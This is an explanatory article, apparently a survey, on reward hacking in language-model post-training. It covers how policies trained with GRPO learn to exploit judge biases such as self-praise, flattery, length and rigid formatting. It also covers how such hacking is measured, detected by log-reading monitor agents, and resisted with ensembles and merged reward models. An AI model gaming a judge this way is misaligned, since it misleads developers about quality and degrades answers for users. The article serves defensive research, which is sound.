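# Making AI judges harder to game: ensembles, rubrics, refreshed judges and judges that reason

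## How a language model's judgments become a training reward

Large language models acquire their general abilities by predicting text. Developers then adjust the models' behaviour in post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A few lines of code can score a response to a mathematics problem with a known answer. Nobody can write such a check for whether a summary is good or medical advice is sound, so developers have a second model produce the score. The model being trained is the policy, and the model that scores its responses is the judge. Some judges are reward models, which output only a number. Others are ordinary language models prompted to grade or compare responses.

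A judge's score is an estimate of quality, and the policy is trained only on that estimate. The policy can therefore learn to raise the score with no matching gain in quality, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers cannot simply stop using judges to avoid the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on a reward model or a judging language model as still the predominant approach where nobody can check the output directly.

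### One training step

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the policy, a model of four to eight billion parameters, writes eight responses to each prompt from a public collection of user instructions. The judge reads each response with its prompt and grades it from 0 to 9. The reward is the average of the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, rather than the single most likely grade. Two responses that would both round to a 7 can therefore receive different rewards. The optimizer then makes the better-scoring responses more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so. Each training step covers a large batch of prompts, and a run lasts up to 1,200 steps.

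How much "better" a response counts as depends on the algorithm. Liu and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained an additional model, often as large as the policy, to predict what score a prompt would normally earn. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of the whole group of responses to the same prompt:

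advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses score 4, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The optimizer raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the last response, lowers it for every token in the first, and has little effect on the middle two. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go.

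Two properties of this formula matter for reward hacking. Subtracting the mean cancels any error that affects all the responses equally, so a judge that scores everything two points too high produces the same advantages as an accurate one. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If three responses score 7.0 and the fourth scores 7.1, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had scored 9. When the other responses score equally, a very slight preference in the judge can therefore affect training as much as a strong one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes more generally that the division gives extra weight to questions on which the scores vary little. Some later variants drop the division, but they then give less weight to hard questions that the policy answers correctly only once or twice in a group.

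The reward is a single number for the whole response. If a response contains a correct answer and praise for that answer, the optimizer reinforces both.

### Where the judge comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge is a reward model that developers fit to human choices. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response *a* to response *b* is σ(r(*a*) − r(*b*)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if *a*'s reward is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then use it to score the policy's responses.

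Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares the responses instead. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gave the method its name. It kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced all the human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgments, based on a short list of written principles called the "constitution".

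Bai and colleagues trained their model in two stages. In the first, a model criticised and revised its own responses to hostile prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions. In the second, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of responses, and a separate feedback model answered a multiple-choice question about which better fitted a given principle. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label for that pair. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

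Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison. They reported that this made the reward model notably more robust than using the same principle throughout, but this was a qualitative impression, and they did not measure how much more training the reward model could withstand. They also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually committed it to one option, which drove the labels close to 0 or 100 percent, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. To counter this, they forced the labels into the range of 40 to 60 percent, after finding that 20 to 80 percent helped less.

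Even so, over-trained policies became too harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or attached the same stock reassurances to most of their replies. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. These methods date from 2022, but they include early versions of most later ideas for strengthening judges: written criteria, combining several criteria, reasoning before the verdict, and changing the criteria when a failure appears.

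Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on the feedback model's judgments, and that reward model takes little compute to run. Newer methods often query the judging language model throughout training, which takes much more compute. When Liu and colleagues used judges that reason, they gave the judge as many machines as the policy.

### Best-of-n and distance from the starting model

A developer can also seek a high score without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. A larger n applies more optimization pressure, meaning it pushes harder toward a high score, as more training steps do in reinforcement learning.

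Both methods shift the output away from what the starting model would have written. Researchers usually measure this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more probable a response is under the new policy than under the starting model, averaged over the new policy's responses. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so sampling sixty times as many responses adds only about four units.

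In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a penalty for this distance, so that the policy maximizes

judge's score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the plain reason for it: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. GRPO in its original form puts the penalty in the training objective and leaves the reward itself untouched; *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04.

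### The training score rises while quality peaks and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard study of what happens as policies are optimized harder against a reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold judge, in place of a human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold judge's scores. Later researchers have copied this design many times. A gold judge of this kind is a better reference than the training judge, but it can also be wrong.

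The score from the training judge kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, flattened, and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β (unrelated to the penalty above) describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce quality later. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), halfway to the point where the whole gain is gone. Under the other formula, it peaks at about 37% of the distance to that point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

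Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so policies could be optimized further against them before quality dropped. More preference data also helped, but below roughly 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the optimization and, somewhat surprisingly, did not game the judge any sooner. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

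Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how the safe distance depends on the data. If M is the number of comparisons behind the judge and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Letting the KL divergence exceed about log M therefore adds no further gain and risks a decline. Doubling the useful distance requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and training judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, fit this law closely.

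Liu and colleagues found that the curve seen with the reward models of 2022 also appears with language-model judges that grade without reasoning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) report the same divergence with rubric rewards, where the judge checks a list of written criteria.

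### Why judges have errors to exploit

Random error in the judge's scores would not by itself make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues show this with a simple case in which the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If quality and noise vary equally, half of any rise in the score is real and half is noise, so the policy improves more slowly than the score suggests but never gets worse. They attribute most of the decline to the policy's move into kinds of response that the judge's training data did not cover. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, which works until the policy starts writing answers far longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

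Other errors come from the labels. Bai and colleagues traced an earlier Anthropic assistant's evasive replies to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasiveness when a prompt was harmful. The reward model learned this preference from their choices, although it was not what the company wanted.

Prompted language models have preferences of their own. Wang and colleagues collect the common ones from earlier studies and from reports of failed training runs:

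- length, where a longer answer scores higher for the same content;
- self-praise, where the response asserts its own quality or correctness;
- format, a liking for particular structures on the page;
- tone, including flattery and warm phrases, and the related habit of agreeing with the user (sycophancy);
- wording, where particular words raise the score.

A judge's score can be modelled as true quality plus a bias term plus noise. The noise changes from one response to the next and largely averages out over thousands of updates, but the bias always favours the same feature. Whenever one response in a group has slightly more of that feature than the others, the update moves the policy a little towards it. Nothing in the procedure moves the policy back unless the feature also lowers the score in some other way.

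### Restraining the policy or hardening the judge

A developer can respond by keeping the policy away from the judge's errors instead of correcting them. The usual tool is a KL penalty, but its record is weak. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did no more than stopping training early. The policy reached the same gold score at a given distance from its starting point with or without it, though they note that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking with their non-reasoning judges.

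The KL penalty can also hold back real learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 in an experiment with automatically checkable rewards and no judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of several recent models have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. The researchers consider this risky when the reward comes from a judge. Their alternative steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot, on the theory that such peaks are often mistakes by the judge. It beat the KL penalty in their tests, but they concede that they have not shown it to work where the judge is wrong over a broad, flat region. A general preference for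 long answers may well be an error of that kind.

Hardening the judge means reducing its errors or making them harder to find and exploit. Developers can combine several judges' scores into one reward, so that one judge's mistake counts for less. They can split the judgment into a rubric and have the judge check one criterion at a time. They can revise the rubric or retrain the judge during training, to fix weaknesses the policy has begun to exploit. They can also have the judge write out its reasoning, or a critique of the response, before scoring it.

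## How to measure whether a judge has become harder to game

Hardening a judge usually delays reward hacking rather than preventing it, as Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models. Comparing defences therefore requires measuring how much optimization a policy needs before it games the judge.

### Units of cost

The simplest unit is the number of training steps before the gold score starts to fall. A developer can read it off a training log and convert it into computing time. But a step with a higher learning rate or a larger batch moves the policy further, so step counts are only comparable between runs that use the same training recipe.

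Distance from the starting model, measured as KL divergence, corrects for part of this, but only within one optimization method. Some changes to a policy add distance without affecting either judge's score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot. An improvement can also look larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured in steps or distance. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a defence that doubles the safe number of steps would roughly quadruple the safe distance.

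For best-of-n, the natural unit is the number of candidates searched. If a defence moves the peak from a KL divergence of 3 to 6, the developer can search about 1,100 candidates instead of about 54.

Some exploits also require skill. A policy that can't reliably produce a pattern the judge overrates will be slow to exploit it, even if the judge overrates it heavily. Researchers can measure this skill by prompting the policy directly for the pattern and counting how often it succeeds. Relying on a policy's lack of skill is risky, because the next policy may have more. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge strategically, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

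None of these units covers how badly the judge fails once the policy starts to exploit it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured both. He trained small policies on school mathematics problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. If F is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and F₀ is that share before training, the fooled fraction is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

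The score h is 0 when the judge is no worse than at the start and 1 when it accepts every wrong answer. Wang defined onset as the step at which h reaches 0.3 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows, and depth as the average of h over steps 101 to 150. With a policy of 0.5 billion parameters, onset and depth varied widely among three judges of similar size. A Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters reached onset at about step 49 and had a depth of 0.37, a Llama judge with 8 billion reached it at step 23 and had a depth of 0.67, and an OLMo judge with 7 billion reached it at step 17 and had a depth of 0.85.

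Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the Qwen judge's estimated onset from step 49 to step 192, mainly because this judge levels off just below 0.5. The study has only two to four runs for each pairing of policy and judge.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough

Developers usually evaluate a judge by counting how often it agrees with labels that people or a gold judge gave to a fixed set of responses. This is easy to do, but the test responses don't come from the policy being trained, which training steers towards responses the judge overrates. If a judge badly overrates one response in a thousand, its accuracy barely drops. But a best-of-n search over a thousand candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one such response, and the judge will probably pick it.

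*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies. A judge's agreement with human labels may also drop on more data of the same sort. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 cases until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it matched them only 51.9% of the time.

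A test set can deliberately include hacked responses. *HARVE* (2026) pairs a good response with a hacked one for each prompt and counts how often a reward model scores the good one higher. Eight open reward models averaged between 67.5% and 84.1%, and some fell below chance on particular kinds of hack. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones. This kind of test is better than ordinary accuracy, but it covers only the exploits its makers included, and a policy in training can find others.

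A judge's score on a fixed test gives some information about how well it will withstand optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Before training, Wang measured how likely each judge was to rate a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, the judges that did better on this test were less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with when hacking began was 0.51, but its interval (−0.18 to 0.92) included zero, so Wang could not establish a link.

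Wang also tested eight candidates for a better predictor. The best had a rank correlation of 0.95 with depth on the first eight pairings, but it did no better than plain accuracy on three new judges. For now, finding out how long a judge lasts requires training a policy against it.

### The two-judge test

A training run needs some outside check on quality. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) stopped every 20 steps and had two judges grade the policy's responses to a separate set of questions. One was the training judge, and the other was a stronger gold judge from a different developer, which cost 20 times as much per word, so they could afford it only for occasional checks. If the training judge's score kept rising while the gold score fell, they took this as a sign of reward hacking. This happened after about step 240 in their main medical run.

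The reasoning allows for a gold judge that is wrong by a fixed amount. Suppose its score at step t is

g(t) = q(t) + c

where q is true quality and c is a constant bias. Then g can fall only if q falls. A gold judge that is always ten points too harsh draws a lower curve with exactly the same shape. Yang and colleagues accordingly read nothing into the size of the gap between the judges and look only at whether the curves diverge.

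The test's weak point is its assumption that c stays constant. The gold judge's errors may change as the policy's style changes, and Yang and colleagues concede that their test cannot rule this out. If the gold judge scores a new style unfairly low, its score falls although quality has not, and the test gives a false alarm. If it overrates the same style as the training judge, both scores rise and the test misses the hacking. The second error is probably more dangerous because nothing on the graph looks wrong. Choosing a gold judge from another model family makes shared biases less likely but does not rule them out. Yang and colleagues also examined the responses. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which points to reward hacking rather than a fault in the gold judge.

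Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because the correct answers are known. In one of Wang's pairings, the share of the policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. In other pairings accuracy stayed flat, but the run might have been too short for the policy to learn more. To test this, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The policy with 1.5 billion parameters then gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy, so the judge had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy still showed no detectable gain, so its flat accuracy is not evidence against the judge.

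He also found that accuracy on the training problems can be misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, but in the four he examined, it rose mostly because the policy's random samples had moved closer to the answer it already gave the highest probability. That answer had not detectably improved.

### CHERRL: adding a known bias to the judge

Researchers can also build a bias into the judge themselves, so that they know exactly what the policy may exploit. Wang and colleagues did this in CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. The policy trains on

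training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

Qwen3.5-27B grades each response against a rubric to give the clean score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The same model, with different instructions, checks the response for one chosen feature and sets the bonus to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The policy, Qwen3-4B, is trained with GRPO. The experiments tested four features (particular words, warm phrases, explicit self-praise and a fixed layout) on two tasks, general instruction following with the VerInstruct dataset and health questions from HealthBench.

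"Clean" means only that the team added no bonus. The underlying judge may have its own biases, and the team checked it only modestly. Two of the researchers graded responses sampled from 24 training steps, and their grades differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

Since the two scores differ only by the bonus, the average gap between them is half the share of responses that show the feature. The team placed the onset at the first step where this gap passed a threshold and the feature also appeared in a minimum share of the top-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations, with gap thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12 and minimum shares from 15% to 30%, and kept the most common result. An onset in CHERRL therefore marks when the feature spreads, which may not be when quality starts to fall.

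The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings.

| Task | Bias | Onset (range over thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | format | none during the run | – |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
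| VerInstruct | format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | tone | none during the run | – |

The team suspects, but did not test, that the feature was too rare in the remaining two settings for the policy to come across it, and that longer training would have led to hacking.

### How soon a policy finds a bias and how fast it exploits it

Wang and colleagues call the first property discoverability and measure it by the onset. The onsets differ by a factor of seven, even though the bonus was the same size in all these runs. The researchers explain the difference with the odds ratio in the table, which they calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This ratio is the odds that a successful response shows the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful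 ones contain warm phrases, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful responses.

Because GRPO reinforces whole responses, a feature that often appears in good ones spreads even without the bonus, and the policy then receives the bonus more often. Within each task, features with higher ratios had earlier onsets. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets on both tasks.

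However, six runs are not many, and the follow-up experiments weaken the case. The team repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and reports that the relationship held throughout, but their figures do not support this across the two settings. With a bonus of 0.3, the HealthBench word bias had a lower odds ratio than the VerInstruct format bias (0.79 against 0.88), so it should have started later, but it started at step 133 and the format bias at step 316. The same mismatch appears with a bonus of 1.0. The odds ratio may still help to rank biases within one task, but it does not seem to predict onsets across tasks.

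Exploitability, the second property, is how fast the feature spreads after the onset. In five of the six hacked runs, it spread rapidly within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, which requires a rigid layout. When the researchers instructed Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in all 300 attempts with particular words, 98.67% with tone and 95% with self-praise, but 66% with the layout. They conclude that the policy is slower to exploit a pattern it has difficulty producing. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single difficult pattern.

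The size of the bonus affected when hacking began and how fast it spread differently. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking of the HealthBench word bias start at step 70 instead of step 133. For the format bias, the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence at every bonus size, possibly in part because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A developer who shrinks a judge's bias without removing it may therefore delay the hacking but not slow it once it begins.

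### Damage that a judge-scored benchmark can miss

Training on the clean score raised the policy's HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. The other two biases that the policy exploited on HealthBench erased most of the gain, with scores of 44.4 and 43.2. The policies trained on VerInstruct showed the same pattern on IFBench, which tests instructions whose fulfilment can be verified. They scored 33.3 after clean training, 27.3 with either the word or format bias, and 23.7 with self-praise.

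A developer who relied only on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares pairs of responses, would have concluded that several damaged policies were fine. The VerInstruct policy with the self-praise bias scored 10.5 there, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the cleanly trained policy's 8.5, although it had lost nearly ten points on IFBench. Among the policies trained on HealthBench, those with the word and tone biases scored within 0.1 of the clean one, though the one with the self-praise bias dropped to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same habits the policies had learned.

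### Finding the onset from training logs

Ordinary training has no clean score to compare with, so Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing files, to find the onset of gaming in the logs. It had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and training scores, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. In successful runs, it compared early and late responses, guessed what had changed, measured how common the suspected habit was at various steps, and narrowed the search to the point where the habit started becoming more common.

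Over the six hacked runs, the better version of the agent missed the reference onsets by 120 steps in total. Of these, 82 came from the gradual format run, where its answer still fell within the reference range. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs missed by 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors, which examined 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing them the training scores did not help. A polite closing line looks harmless in a single response, and one can see the problem only by noticing that almost every response has acquired one.

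The agent cost about five cents per run, so a developer could afford to use it routinely. It identified the cause of hacking less reliably than the timing, and one version attributed the hacking in a self-praise run to formatting. The evaluation included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run.

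## Combining the scores of several judges

An ensemble is a group of judges whose scores a developer combines into one reward. If a response fools only one member, the other members' scores keep the reward lower. The developer chooses the members, puts their scores on a common scale, combines the scores by some rule, and trains the policy on the result as with a single judge.

### Choosing members and matching their scales

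The way to get several reward models with the least compute is to fine-tune one pretrained model several times on the same preference data, with a different random seed each time. The seed sets the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training data. Pretraining a separate model for each reward model gives more varied judges but takes far more compute. Prompted judges need no training, so a developer can use existing models from different companies.

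Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula don't automatically share a scale, because the formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to a model's reward for every response to a prompt changes none of the preferences it predicts. Two members of an ensemble can therefore agree on every comparison while one scores the responses between 1 and 3 and the other scores them between 6 and 8. If the ensemble uses the lowest score, the second member then has no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fixed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the two rewards in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

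With an average, such offsets do no harm in GRPO, because they cancel when it subtracts the group mean. Differences in spread remain, so a judge that grades from 0 to 100 would outweigh one that grades from 0 to 10. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, rescale each judge's raw score s as

r = (s − μ) / τ

where μ and τ are that judge's offset and scale, estimated on responses set aside for the purpose.

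Rescaling does not help if the members measure different things. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. When they added the two rewards, the models learned to give very short guesses, and a model with 4 billion parameters solved only 22% of the problems in at least one of four attempts. It solved 58% when short answers earned the second reward only if they were correct. Standardizing each reward separately did not prevent the collapse. A panel with one member that grades only something easy, such as tone, might fail in the same way, so it is safer to have every member judge overall quality.

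### Rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. With r₁ to r_k for the scores of k judges, these are:

mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum: R = min(r₁, …, r_k)

penalized mean: R = mean − λ × variance

The variance measures how much the judges disagree about a response, and λ sets how much that disagreement lowers the combined score. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead and also test the median.

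If the judges answer only yes or no, the developer can count votes. A majority vote accepts a response when more than half the judges do, and a unanimous vote accepts it only when all of them do. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies the unanimous rule to database queries written by language models, where accepting a wrong query is worse than rejecting a right one. If yes scores 1 and no scores 0, a unanimous vote is the same as taking the minimum score, and a majority vote among an odd number of judges is the same as taking the median.

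Votes make a coarse training reward. When every response in a GRPO group passes, or every one fails, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Requiring unanimous approval also sharply increases the share of good responses rejected as the panel grows. If each of five judges wrongly rejects 10% of good responses, and their mistakes are independent, the panel rejects 41% of them.

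The table compares four responses scored by three judges, with λ = 0.5. For the vote, each judge compares the response in that column with the honest answer and picks the one it scores higher.

| Rule | Honest answer (6, 6, 6) | Exploit that fools one judge (9, 4, 5) | Exploit that fools all three (9, 8, 9) | Excellent answer that one judge misreads (9, 9, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6 | 8.67 | 7.33 |
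| Median | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Minimum | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Penalized mean | 6 | 3.67 | 8.56 | 4.56 |
| Votes against the honest answer | – | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Under the mean, the exploit that fools one judge ties with the honest answer, and it wins if the policy pushes that judge's score from 9 to 10. Under the penalized mean, the same push lowers the reward from 3.67 to 2.89 because it increases the disagreement between the judges. The minimum doesn't change, so the policy gains nothing from fooling one judge more thoroughly.

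The last column shows the drawback of this caution. The minimum and the penalized mean both rank an excellent answer below a mediocre one because a single judge misread it. The exploit that fools all three judges scores higher than the honest answer under every rule.

GRPO can also undo the protection that averaging gives, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. With three judges, one judge's bias moves the mean by only a third as much as it would if that judge scored alone. But when the responses in a group otherwise score equally, the division restores the bias to full strength.

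### What ensembles of reward models achieved

Coste and colleagues used the experimental design of Gao and colleagues to test ensembles. Their gold judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to roughly match how often human annotators disagree. They then trained five small reward models on the same data with different seeds and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. The main results come from 44-million-parameter reward models.

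In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules beat the average single reward model on the gold score, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the penalized mean, but it did under the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

Combining scores worked less well under reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), using the minimum or the penalized mean reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then ended up considerably worse.

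Coste and colleagues also tracked the disagreement among members during training. With noisy labels, it rose to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy trained on the mean, but to only about 1.2 times when the reward included the penalty. This fits the explanation that a policy trained on the mean learns to produce responses that one member overrates.

These results probably overstate how well ensembles work. The gold judge supplied the training labels and also graded the policy, so any bias it had counted as quality. If it favoured long answers, all five members could learn to favour them too, and the gold score would rise as the answers grew longer.

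Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks, which were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are faithful to a news article. They used preference data from human annotators for the first two. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned every copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

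The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the same kind, but they differed much more on the policy's own output. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses.

The researchers therefore compared ensembles of five separately pretrained reward models with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n on the Reddit task, with the largest reward models and their scores averaged, the response chosen by the separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model on average. The separately pretrained ensembles also led to the least reward hacking in reinforcement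 learning.

The combination rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, although cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on the Reddit task. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem, and none of the five other methods they tried, including the minimum and a disagreement penalty, chose detectably better solutions than the mean. But their test had only 120 problems and a policy that solved about 3% of them, so it could have missed a moderate advantage. The two studies suggest that a developer should spend more effort on finding judges that differ from one another than on choosing a rule.

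Separate pretraining did not make the members different enough. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that the policy acquired even when it trained on a separately pretrained ensemble:

- The assistant put about half its answers in list form, against roughly 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied much longer stretches of the original post.
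- Summaries of news articles became very short.
- The same news summaries left out most of the numbers.

Training against the individual members produced the same habits. The researchers' explanation is that members disagree mainly about responses that resemble their training data but are hard to rank. On responses far from that data, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A disagreement penalty then has nothing to penalize, even though these responses are where it is needed most.

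### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models has to run all five on every response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by merging the models. They start from one pretrained model, fine-tune it M times with different settings and data orders, and average the resulting weights:

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

Here φ₁ to φ_M are the full sets of weights, and φ defines a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any of its members. The members also start from different checkpoints of an earlier training stage, to make them more varied.

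Averaging the models' weights works here because fine-tuning moves them only a short way from their common starting point, and weights along the line between them still give an accurate model. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one, so this method cannot merge models from different families.

A merged model scores new responses about as accurately as the average of its members' scores, and it is less affected by wrong labels. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each fine-tuning run learns a given feature with probability p. The feature's influence is proportional to p when scores are averaged and to p² when the models' weights are averaged. Averaging weights instead of scores would reduce the influence of a feature that 90% of runs learn from 0.9 to 0.81, and that of a feature only 20% learn from 0.2 to 0.04. Merging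 therefore suppresses quirks of individual runs, such as memorized labelling errors, but a bias that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full influence.

In reinforcement learning on the Reddit summaries, a policy trained on a merged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model. Merging more models, up to ten, raised the policy's scores from a separate, larger reward model and delayed the collapse of those scores, but did not prevent it. Ramé and colleagues compared merging with score averaging only for two models, because larger ensembles required too many computing resources, so its advantage over an ensemble of five or ten is untested. The language model that decided the comparisons had also labelled the training data, which raises the same doubt as the gold judge in the study by Coste and colleagues.

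Another way to save computing resources is to give one reward model several output layers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a model with three such layers led to gold scores similar to those from three complete reward models. Since the layers share the rest of the network, they probably have more errors in common than separate models would.

### Panels of models from different families

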